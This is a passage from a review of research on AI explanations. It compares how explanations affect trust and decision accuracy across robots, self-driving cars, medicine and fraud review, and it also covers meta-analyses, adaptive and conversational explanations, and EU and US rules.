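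| **Knowledge of the task** | Knows the home but not the robot (I) | Knows how to drive (I) | May not know how to drive (I) | Expert (E) | Usually little (I) |
| **Ambiguity** | Usually low (I) | Usually low (I) | Usually low (I) | Varies between scans (I) | Often high (I) |
| **Time and attention** | Usually minutes (I) | Seconds, while driving (I) | Plenty, except in an emergency (I) | Often seconds per image (E) | Hours or days, except in an emergency (I) |
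| **Ability to act** | Can wait, help or switch it off (I) | Can steer or brake (E) | Very limited until the next ride (I) | Can overrule the AI (E) | Can seek care or another opinion (I) |

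## Could the differences come from how the studies were run?

Results may also differ between settings because researchers in each field run different kinds of experiments. Most of the robot studies used volunteers who watched videos or played an online game. Studies of self-driving cars usually put members of the public in a simulator or showed them videos, and asked how much they trusted the car. Medical studies more often recruited professionals and counted correct diagnoses, and many compared advice that came with an explanation with no advice. If explanations raise stated trust more easily than accuracy, they will seem to work better for passengers than for doctors, even if both groups respond to them in the same way.

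Some of these differences are part of the setting, such as radiologists' training or the fact that passengers have no diagnosis to make. Researchers choose others, such as when to show the advice or how often a simulated AI is wrong. Changing the method while keeping the setting fixed shows how much these choices matter.

### The same analysts in two experiments

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three professional fraud analysts who review purchases for an online retailer. The retailer's AI model scores every purchase for risk, and the analysts decide on those in the uncertain middle range. They first judged 200 purchases from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they judged 300 with feature contributions from each of three programs, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. The researchers chose the purchases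 so that half were fraudulent.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same retailer, model and analysts, but made it more like the analysts' daily work. The share of fraudulent purchases matched the actual rate of 15%. Analysts could pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, and they judged 500 purchases under each condition. The study also added two sham explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

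The 2024 team's main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what the retailer would have earned with perfect decisions. The team estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts. Blocking a genuine $100 purchase costs $80 on average, because the customer may pay another way or never come back.

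| | 2021: correct decisions | 2021: time | 2024: correct decisions | 2024: time | 2024: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 seconds | 77% | 79 seconds | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 seconds | 82% | 51 seconds | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 59% | 50 seconds | 83% | 58 seconds | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 60% | 46 seconds | 82% | 67 seconds | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 seconds | 81% | 66 seconds | 10.0% |
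| With random features | not tested | not tested | 83% | 56 seconds | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81% | 62 seconds | 9.7% |

In the 2021 study, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the 2024 study, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Explanations in that study made no significant difference to accuracy or lost revenue, and both SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts down. Analysts made much the same decisions with sham explanations as with real ones, but they said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone.

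Neither experiment showed that explanations made these analysts more accurate. Jesus and colleagues reported in 2021 that the gain in accuracy over the score alone was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues, however, write that the 2021 study found a significant gain from explanations, and they call their own conclusion drastically different.

The published figures allow a rough test of what changed, if each decision is treated as independent. Averaged over the three programs, explanations added about 7 points to accuracy in 2021 and nothing in 2024, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.09). The change in the effect of the AI's advice is clearer. Its score lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by 6 in 2024, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* is about 0.003).

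The fraud rate can change which condition looks best even if analysts judge purchases the same way. In 2021, analysts caught 36% of frauds with the data alone and 26% to 31% with explanations. They wrongly blocked 16% of genuine purchases with the data alone and 10% to 13% with explanations. When half the purchases are fraudulent, these rates make accuracy higher with the data alone. If 15% had been fraudulent, the same rates would have given an accuracy of 77% with the data alone and 78% to 80% with explanations.

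Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well analysts do this job. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time in 2024, more often than the real analysts under any condition. But if all the purchases had been worth the same, that analyst would have lost the retailer about 13% of its revenue, which is worse than any figure in the table.

The choice of measure also affected the speed results. The 2024 times include a ten-minute penalty for every purchase that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. That penalty accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved, and for 6 of the 16 seconds that SHAP added. In 2021, analysts could not pass purchases on, so this effect could not have appeared in that experiment.

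Both experiments introduced the data, the score and the explanations in that order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparisons. The analysts had also seen scores and explanations in the first experiment before starting the second. Three analysts are too few to determine which design change between the two experiments mattered most.

### Answering before or after the advice

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the results change when people answer before seeing the AI's advice, as they do in many experiments. The 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged which of 15 students would drop out. A simulated AI gave advice and was wrong about four of the students. About half the participants saw the advice at once, and the rest answered first. In each group, about half also saw the three facts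 about the student that best supported the AI's prediction.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice raised the odds that people accepted wrong advice by about 60%. This is surprising because researchers have proposed this step to make people think for themselves. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment on medicines for aliens, people over-relied on the AI less when they answered first. Spillner and colleagues also cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often after committing to an answer. The effect may depend on the task. The new result also rests on only four pieces of wrong advice, so one or two misleading cases could have influenced it.

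The order also changed how explanations affected trust. On a five-point scale, people who answered first trusted the AI 0.14 points more with explanations than without. People who saw the advice at once trusted it 0.16 points less with explanations. Both differences are small, but the gap between them is statistically significant. Two teams could therefore test the same explanation in the same setting and disagree about whether it raises trust, only because they showed the advice at different times.

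Comparisons between fields could be distorted because some studies ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, and others don't. Raees and Papangelis report that this step has become standard in recent studies of reliance. But a passenger in a self-driving car never decides how the car should brake before it does, and experiments with passengers rarely include such a step.

Spillner and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.25 between people's trust scores and how often they agreed with the AI, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Two measures of behaviour, how often people agreed with the AI and how often they switched to its answer, correlated more strongly, at 0.70. If car researchers measure trust and medical researchers measure agreement, their results could easily differ even if the setting made no difference.

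### How often the AI is right

Researchers who simulate an AI also choose how often it is right, and this can determine whether explanations appear to help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) set its AI to be right 75% of the time. Explanations raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 63.9%, but across the four ways of presenting the advice, people's behaviour changed almost exactly as if they had agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

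If people follow both right and wrong advice more often by the same amount *d*, and the AI is right with probability *p*, the formula for accuracy changes by:

***pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* = (2*p* − 1)*d***

If *p* is 75%, agreeing 4.2 points more often raises accuracy by 2.1 points, which matches the gain in the experiment. If *p* is 50%, accuracy doesn't change, and if *p* is 40%, it falls by 0.8 points.

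The experiments in earlier sections used very different values of *p*. The AI that gave advice on strep throat was always right, the faulty scouting robots in the 2018 experiment were right 80% of the time, and the language model that answered science problems for high-school graduates was right half the time. An explanation that only made people more likely to agree with the AI would look helpful in the first two and useless in the third. Researchers may have chosen these values for good reasons, such as including enough errors to study, but we can learn little about hospitals or robots from those choices.

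### Simplified tasks

Some studies replace people's real decision with a task that is easier to test, such as predicting what the AI will answer. In the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), example plates helped people more than ingredient lists did when the AI was wrong, but this difference did not appear in a test of that kind.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found that the task also mattered across a much larger set of studies. The review covers 68 studies of heatmaps, 47 of which compared heatmaps with no explanation. Of those, 26 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect. The counts overlap because many studies had different results for different images or measures.

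Heatmaps helped more often when people had to answer questions about the AI, such as whether it relied on a misleading cue, than when they had to classify the image themselves. They helped with questions about the AI mostly when it was wrong, and with classifying images mostly when it was right. The technique used to produce the heatmap made surprisingly little difference.

Even tasks that look identical can require different skills. Müller describes three experiments from 2022 in which people had to predict the AI's answer. Heatmaps helped them detect a bias and learn how the AI told similar leaves apart, but did not help them understand why it kept misclassifying certain images.

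The choice of comparison also mattered. The only two studies that found heatmaps useful for classifying simple pictures used weak comparisons. One compared people's results with random guessing, and the other compared parts of an image that the AI had used with parts chosen at random. Neither showed that a heatmap improves on the AI's answer alone.

Müller does not attribute all of this variation to method, because a task can be part of the setting. A question about the AI is realistic for software developers who check a model for bias, since they need to understand what it is doing, but for a radiologist it would be a substitute for the real job. At least 62% of the heatmap studies used lay people and only 9% used experts in the subject of the images, so many of the results provide little evidence about professional work.

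### Pooling the results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average and measures how much those results differ. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. This correlation is weak by the usual standards and accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. It also doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust.

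The studies were highly heterogeneous, meaning that their results differed by more than chance would produce. Even if explanations had the same effect everywhere, results would differ slightly because each study samples different people. The *I*² statistic estimates the share of the variation between results that this sampling doesn't explain, which was 78% in Atf and Lewis's analysis.

*I*² is a share, so it does not measure how large the differences are. A second statistic, τ², estimates how much the true effects vary. Atf and Lewis report a τ² of 0.009. Its square root, about 0.095, is the standard deviation of the true correlations. If those follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38. The connection between explainability and trust therefore ranged from almost none in some studies to about twice the average in others. The published interval is much narrower because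 it describes only the uncertainty about the average.

Atf and Lewis did not test whether results differed by setting, so the variation between the studies they analyzed is not evidence that the setting matters. By their count, 60 of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires and 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. That difference in method could account for some of the variation, as could differences between hospitals, cars and other settings.

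Meta-analyses of task performance show more clearly what explanations add. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled three times as many. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. All three report effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores differ.

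| | Comparison | Average effect | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice with unexplained advice | 0.07 (not significant) | 57% |
| Haag | Explained advice with unexplained advice | 0.09 | 50% |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice with no advice | 0.59 | 85% |
| Haag | Explained advice with no advice | 0.52 | 86% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Generative AI with no AI | 0.53 | 93% |

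An effect of 0.09 means that an average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people who had only the advice. The effect of explained advice compared with no advice is almost six times as large, because it includes the benefit of the advice itself. Explanations will therefore seem much better in a field where researchers usually make that second comparison. Amarasinghe and colleagues give an example from surgery, where five anaesthetists predicted dangerous falls in blood oxygen better with explained AI advice than alone. The experiment did not test unexplained advice, so the explanations may have added nothing.

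Results also vary widely around the averages. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect of adding explanations in another study could lie anywhere from −0.59 (considerable harm) to 0.74 (considerable benefit), but their estimate rests on only 11 comparisons. Haag had 68, and removing the five most unusual reduced *I*² from 50% to 15% while barely changing the average. Removing outliers always makes the remaining results look more alike, but the size of the drop suggests that explanations made little difference to accuracy in most of these experiments.

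Haag suggests that the five outliers reflect differences in context but did not test the effect of setting, so the outliers could equally reflect unusual methods. The effect did not differ significantly between styles of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

The average effect was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. It was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. But *I*² was still 53%, so the high-risk studies inflate the average but do not explain why results vary.

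Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, and that paid online participants gained less than others. The second finding suggests that a field that relies on paid online participants could underestimate how useful AI is. But both gains were measured against people working alone, so neither finding shows what the explanations added. In Senoner's circuit-board experiment, which did isolate the effect of explanations, heatmaps helped lay people and factory inspectors to a similar degree.

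The team also recorded each task's subject area but doesn't discuss differences between areas. It warns that study features overlap, so an apparent effect of explanations may come from another feature of the experiments that used them. In an earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the same researchers identified people's ability, the AI's ability and the type of task as moderators. All three vary between settings, but researchers also control them when they recruit participants, build a simulated AI and choose a task.

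### How much is setting, and how much is method?

We can't use any of these analyses to work out what percentage of the differences comes from the setting, the method or the quality of the explanations. The 78% in Atf and Lewis's analysis covers all three, along with everything else except chance. It would be hard to separate them by reanalysing the same studies if most car studies use a simulator to measure trust and most medical studies measure professionals' accuracy.

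Still, the effects of method are easier to demonstrate. In Haag's data, changing the comparison from unexplained advice to no advice adds 0.43 standard deviations to the average effect. The average effect also differs by 0.23 between studies with a high and a low risk of bias. With the fraud analysts, a new study design changed the apparent effect of the AI's score from harmful to helpful. Differences of this size could produce much of the disagreement between fields even if the setting had no influence.

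The evidence for an effect of setting is weaker. The clearest comes from Senoner and colleagues, whose heatmaps helped factory inspectors, but not radiologists, catch the AI's errors. Even that difference could come from the different techniques used to make the heatmaps or from the small number of AI errors in each job. The differences Ahn and colleagues found between loans, journeys and medical results could come from the wording or the outcome.

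The setting probably makes little difference to how much explanations improve average accuracy on classification tasks, because they add so little in most of the experiments that Haag pooled. It may matter more for trust and for whether people catch errors, since those results vary more. To find out, researchers would have to vary both the setting and the method in the same programme of experiments. The fraud studies varied the method in one setting, and Senoner and colleagues compared two settings with one method, but none of these studies varied both.

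## How can explanations be fitted to their setting, and does fitting them help?

Designers must decide what their systems will tell people, even though nobody has separated the effects of setting from those of method. They can choose a style for each setting in advance, let the system adapt its explanations during use, or let users ask for more. For example, a car maker could have the car announce every hazard, speak only when a passenger seems uneasy, or answer questions. An adaptive system is harder to build than a fixed explanation, so it is worth building only if it works better than a good fixed one.

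### Choosing a style in advance

Designers need to know which qualities of an explanation matter for the job. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 online workers with investments to rate how important each of 12 qualities was for each of several purposes, on a five-point scale. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or lending, while the online workers considered only an AI investment adviser.

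Both groups together gave these ranks (out of 12) and average ratings to four of the qualities:

| | Judging what the AI can do | Deciding with its advice | Adjusting how it behaves | Auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4th (4.1) | 3rd (4.2) | 3rd (4.3) | 1st (4.7) |
| Complete | 11th (3.5) | 10th (3.3) | 7th (3.8) | 3rd (4.3) |
| Easy to understand | 1st (4.2) | 4th (4.1) | 8th (3.7) | 7th (3.6) |
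| Tailored to the user | 6th (3.9) | 8th (3.6) | 10th (3.5) | 10th (2.9) |

Completeness changed rank the most from one purpose to another. An auditor has to check everything that went into a decision, while someone deciding whether to take advice mainly wants to know how certain the AI is. Information about certainty ranked first for that second purpose. Ahn's participants liked complete explanations best, but they were reading about decisions an AI system had already made.

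The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between the five applications. The purpose of an explanation may therefore matter more than the setting, and a doctor and a lender who both have to act on AI advice may need similar explanations. But only about seven experts considered each application, so the survey could easily have missed a difference, and none of the applications involved a robot or a car. The evidence that purpose matters is also less clear than it looks, because the test statistic that Liao and colleagues print beside its *p*-value (*p* = 0.038) duplicates the one for another effect.

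Experts and lay people disagreed about whether the system should tailor its explanations or users should ask for what they need. For decisions with AI advice, experts rated the ability to answer follow-up questions highest (4.3), while lay people ranked it seventh (3.8). For adjusting the AI, lay people rated tailoring 4.1, while experts rated it 2.9. Liao and colleagues suggest that lay people would rather the system offer the right explanation than have to ask for it.

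The team proposes using the ratings as weights. A designer scores an explanation on each quality, multiplies each score by the quality's importance for the purpose, and adds up the results. Suppose one explanation scores 0.9 for being easy to understand and 0.3 for completeness, and another has the opposite scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the easier explanation totals 0.63 and the other 0.57 for decisions with AI advice, but the easier one is behind by the same margin for auditing. The choice does change with the purpose, but the margin is small even with two qualities whose importance varies a lot, so a slight error in scoring could reverse it. The weights also come from people's opinions of explanations, which have often been a poor guide to what helps them.

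A more direct method is to ask the people who will receive the explanations. In *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) proposes that developers identify everyone with an interest in a system, find out what each person wants explained, turn the answers into technical requirements and look for methods that meet them. Patel tried this procedure in 26 interviews about crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. The interviewees included drivers, pedestrians, first responders, lawyers and AI developers. The procedure produced requirements for different people, but Patel did not test whether explanations that met those requirements would help anyone.

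### Adapting during use

An adaptive system has to find out about the user or the situation, select content to match, and choose when to deliver it. The smartwatch prototype in *Less or More* did all three:

1. **Sensing.** Image-recognition models turned video from a head-mounted camera into a list of the wearer's recent actions and the objects in view.
2. **Selecting.** GPT-4 used the list to infer the wearer's activity, location and goal, and recommended something to do on a digital device. The structured explanation showed only the activity, object, location and goal, as icons and a few words.
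3. **Timing.** The system generated the recommendation once and then five more times with some randomness. It combined GPT-4's stated confidence with how closely the repeats matched the original. If the resulting confidence was low, the explanation appeared automatically. Otherwise the wearer had to ask for it.

Khaled and Ehab (2024), in *ConEX*, describe the selecting step in more detail. Their prototype recommends films, and it gets the user's mood, company and time of day by asking rather than sensing. In their example, it explains why a recommender suggested the film *Lethal Weapon 4*:

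| Step | Leading genres | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how much each genre counted | Film noir 0.74, thriller 0.66 | None yet |
| Drop genres that the film does not have or that counted against it | Comedy 0.32, action 0.31 | It is a comedy |
| Add the genre's share of the user's favourite films | Action 0.81, comedy 0.73 | It is an action film, like half of your favourites |
| Add mood, company and time of day | Action | An action film will lift your mood this morning |

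The filter removes obviously wrong genres, such as film noir for *Lethal Weapon 4*. But in 88.4% of test cases, the film did not belong to the genre with the highest estimate. That suggests the estimates were a poor guide to the recommender's behaviour, and the filter hides this from the user.

Khaled and Ehab argue that choosing action over comedy is not misleading, because both counted in the film's favour. The prototype can also mention that one of the user's favourite actors is in the film, which is harder to defend because the recommender never used information about actors. This gives the user a reason to watch the film but doesn't explain why the system recommended it. In a survey of 136 people, the plain genre explanation was the least popular on every question. The version with the user's favourites did best for honesty, transparency and overall trustworthiness, while the version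 written for the user's mood did best for reflecting people's interests. The survey could not show whether anyone chose better films.

A system can also learn about users from their reactions. Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, designed a rescue robot that corrects people's mistaken beliefs about its task. It first groups people by which corrections they need. With a new user, it starts with a guess about which type they are and updates the guess each time they mark one of its actions as expected or unexpected:

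**new probability of a type ∝ old probability × chance that this type would react this way**

Suppose users fall into five equally likely types, and only one type believes that refuelling is pointless. That type finds refuelling unexpected 90% of the time, and the others 10% of the time. If the user marks refuelling as unexpected, the probability that the user is that type rises from 20% to 69%. A second clue of the same strength raises it to 95%. The robot then chooses its corrections by weighing the drawback of sending another message against the drawback of leaving an action unexplained.

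Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, built a more elaborate system that tracks both what users like and what helps them. They tested it in a simulated self-driving car, where the passenger chose the direction at each junction with advice that was wrong about 30% of the time. The advice came with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree (a flowchart of true-or-false tests). When the advice was wrong, the explanation contained a clue, such as a mention of the weather.

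The system kept one score for how much the passenger liked each style and another for how rarely they made mistakes with it. A neural network predicted where the passenger would turn. The system then chose a style at random, with these probabilities:

**chance of a style = λ × its share by preference + (1 − λ) × its share by performance**

λ is high when the system predicts that the passenger will take the best turn and low when it predicts a mistake. Suppose a passenger's shares for sentences, images and trees are 60%, 30% and 10% by preference, but 30%, 10% and 60% by performance. If λ is 0.9, the passenger has a 57% chance of getting a sentence and a 15% chance of a tree. If λ is 0.1, the chances are 33% for a sentence and 55% for a tree.

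To detect when a passenger is about to make a mistake, this design already needs information about the best turn. There would be no reason for a real car with that information to give wrong advice. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the information may be hard to get outside the laboratory and suggest that satellite navigation could supply it.

### Letting users ask for more

Conversation seems the most natural way to fit an explanation to a person, because the person decides what to ask and the system doesn't have to guess which alternative they have in mind. Early studies found that people answered questions about a model faster when they could ask about it in conversation. But someone who can answer questions about a model may still make bad decisions with its advice.

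*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people each decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They answered alone, saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore the same five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a chat with ready-made questions, or a free chat with a language model.

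| | Advice only | Dashboard | Ready-made questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |

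The differences in accuracy were not significant (*p* = 0.059), and every group would have been more accurate if it had always followed the AI. When the AI was wrong, people given any of the explanations were significantly worse at keeping a right answer than people given none, and those who chatted with the language model were significantly worse than those who used the dashboard. The language model group also had the poorest understanding of which factors most affected the AI's answers. A fifth group used a chat that steered them back to the factors behind their own first answer, but they did no better than people who used the ordinary chat.

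The researchers suspect that a fluent conversation makes people feel they understand when they don't. The language model group was added to the registered plan later, so its results need repeating. Still, people who spent almost three times as long on the task as those given no explanation made correct decisions about as often.

In the preliminary study *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared chatting with a language model to reading a fixed page of questions and answers. Their 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately poor model, which predicted high demand in strong winds, for example. Everyone could see charts of feature contributions, but participants could use the chat or the question page only while learning how the prediction model worked.

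In the test afterwards, people's predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, and the model's by 121. The average error was 101 with the chat and 98 with the question page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also did about equally well at explaining the model and finding its weak points. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a larger sample to change these results much, but their figures are compatible with the chat making the average error anywhere from 10 rentals smaller to 15 larger. Participants used both kinds of help only modestly, so the study provides little evidence about people who ask many questions.

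### Does adaptation beat a good fixed explanation?

Soni and colleagues report the clearest success. They gave each of 40 people two false beliefs about the rescue robot, and each pair of beliefs matched one of five user types. For 20 people, the robot worked out each person's type and corrected those two beliefs. For the other 20, it gave a fixed set of corrections that would satisfy all five types.

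| | Fixed corrections | Personalised corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 120 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Actions still unexplained at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.60 | 3.45 |

All three differences were significant, but the test's design favoured personalisation. The robot had learned the five types from simulated people with exactly the false beliefs that the researchers then taught the participants. Real users would not fit the types so closely. The fixed explanation was also a weak comparison, because it included corrections that most people did not need. Personalisation may have helped by giving people less to read and remember, which a shorter fixed explanation could also do.

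Silva and colleagues compared the balanced system with a stronger alternative, explanations written as sentences. In an initial study with 30 people, sentences were the most popular style, and people accepted less wrong advice with them than with highlighted images. Another 60 people then each tried the balanced system and one alternative. People accepted significantly less wrong advice with the balanced system than with randomly chosen styles, but it was not significantly better or worse than sentences alone on any measure.

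Silva and colleagues conclude that their adaptive system will not do worse than the best fixed style. Only about 15 people made the comparison, which is too few people to support that conclusion or to rule out a considerable difference in either direction. If the result holds up, adaptation would mainly be useful when nobody knows which fixed style is best. Here, a study of 30 people was enough to identify the best style, without a system that tracks every user.

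Adapting the timing has had mixed results. In the smartwatch experiment, 44 people tried several versions. Structured explanations that appeared automatically only when the AI was unsure improved trust and satisfaction less than those always on display. People liked having control over the display but found requesting explanations a nuisance. Hamid's selective car interrupted passengers less, but they trusted it no more. It followed fixed rules, so the result supports choosing good moments to explain but doesn't show that learning about each passenger helps.

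The case for personalisation would be stronger if the same explanation had opposite effects on different people. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does Not Fit all*, found some evidence of this when they reanalysed two online experiments with 242 people in all, one on loans and one on job applications. The AI's advice came with either feature contributions or a summary of the model's rules. The researchers grouped people by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. The table shows how often people followed the AI when its advice was wrong and its confidence was low.

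| | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of rules | 28% | 17% |
| Feature contributions | 11% | 24% |

Feature contributions reduced over-reliance among people who don't enjoy thinking hard and increased it among those who do. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking hard examine the explanation more closely and persuade themselves to accept the AI's answer. But the result is based on 133 decisions and is only just significant (*p* = 0.041). The size of the effect is also unclear, because the paper's own regression implies much higher rates of over-reliance for job applications. With feature contributions, these rates fall from 81% to 62% in the first group and rise from 67% to 80% in the second. Everyone in the analysis saw an explanation with the advice, and no system adapted to the user, so the result shows only that adapting explanations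 might help.

### What adaptation can cost

A system that adapts to people will sometimes misjudge them. Based on the percentages in Cau and Spano's table, if half of users have a high need for cognition, over-reliance would be an estimated 17.5% when everyone gets feature contributions and 14% when each user gets the explanation that suits them better. But each wrong guess would give a user the worse explanation, so the system would have to guess right about 71% of the time to do as well as giving everyone feature contributions.

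Even a correct guess may not help overall. When the AI was right but unsure, people made correct decisions about 59% of the time with feature contributions and 49% with the summary of rules. If this advantage of roughly 9 points applies to everyone, switching people with a high need for cognition to the summary would raise their share of correct decisions by 7 points when the AI was wrong but lower it by 9 when the AI was right. The switch would help overall only if more than about 56% of the AI's unsure answers were wrong. In that case, with only two possible answers, it would be better to do the opposite of what the AI advised. The larger effect in the regression for job applications would lower the threshold to about 41%.

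Adaptation also needs personal data. The film prototype stores people's age, sex, occupation and ratings, and asks about their mood and who they are with. The smartwatch design relies on a camera that records whatever the wearer sees, including other people. *TimelyTale* used passengers' physiological signals. In a hospital or a home, this information could be more sensitive than the decision the system is explaining. Some of Ahn's participants already objected to the use of personal details.

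Explanations that vary between people or over time can also cause confusion. If two radiologists get different reasons for the same prediction, they may think they disagree about the scan when they have only seen different parts of the model's reasoning. An accident investigator would need a record of what the system told each person. In Silva's initial study, each journey used a single style of explanation, because switching styles might itself cause repeated mistakes.

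The most serious risk is that a system learns to give explanations people like, even when those explanations lead to worse decisions. Silva and colleagues tested a version that chose explanations based only on which styles passengers liked. Passengers rated it higher during the journey than the balanced system, but they accepted significantly more wrong advice and took longer routes. The film prototype's mood-based explanation, which ended by urging the user not to miss out, reads more like an advertisement than an account of how the recommender works.

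### What the rules require

The law requires explanations in some settings but mostly doesn't specify their style. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. The people overseeing such a system must be able to overrule it and must stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much. The Act as published in 2024 also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, such as a refused loan.

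Many of these duties do not apply yet. The Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment moved the deadline for high-risk systems in eight listed areas, including lending and recruitment, to 2 December 2027. The deadline is August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, which in the 2024 text included many medical devices. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, but it does not require the system to give reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly buy time.

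The 2024 Act leaves cars largely to the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles. So although the Act may require a bank to explain a refused loan, it does not require anyone to explain to a passenger why a self-driving car stopped suddenly.

US law puts more weight on whether a clinician can check the advice. Since 2016, it has exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the software. This condition is close to what Fok and Weld call verifiability. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a program that reads X-rays cannot qualify by providing a heatmap. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, also treated software for urgent decisions as outside the exemption,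 because clinicians may not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The US rules thus take account of whether users can check an explanation and whether they have time to, both of which differ between settings.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering body IEEE, sets transparency levels for robots and other autonomous systems. The levels run from 0 to 5 and are defined separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. At the middle levels for users, the system should be able to answer questions about what it has just done and what it would do in other circumstances. At the highest level, it should explain itself continuously and adapt its explanations to the user's needs and situation. The ranking is a sensible measure of how much information a system can offer, but experiments so far give little reason to expect that these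 adaptive explanations lead to better decisions than a good fixed one.
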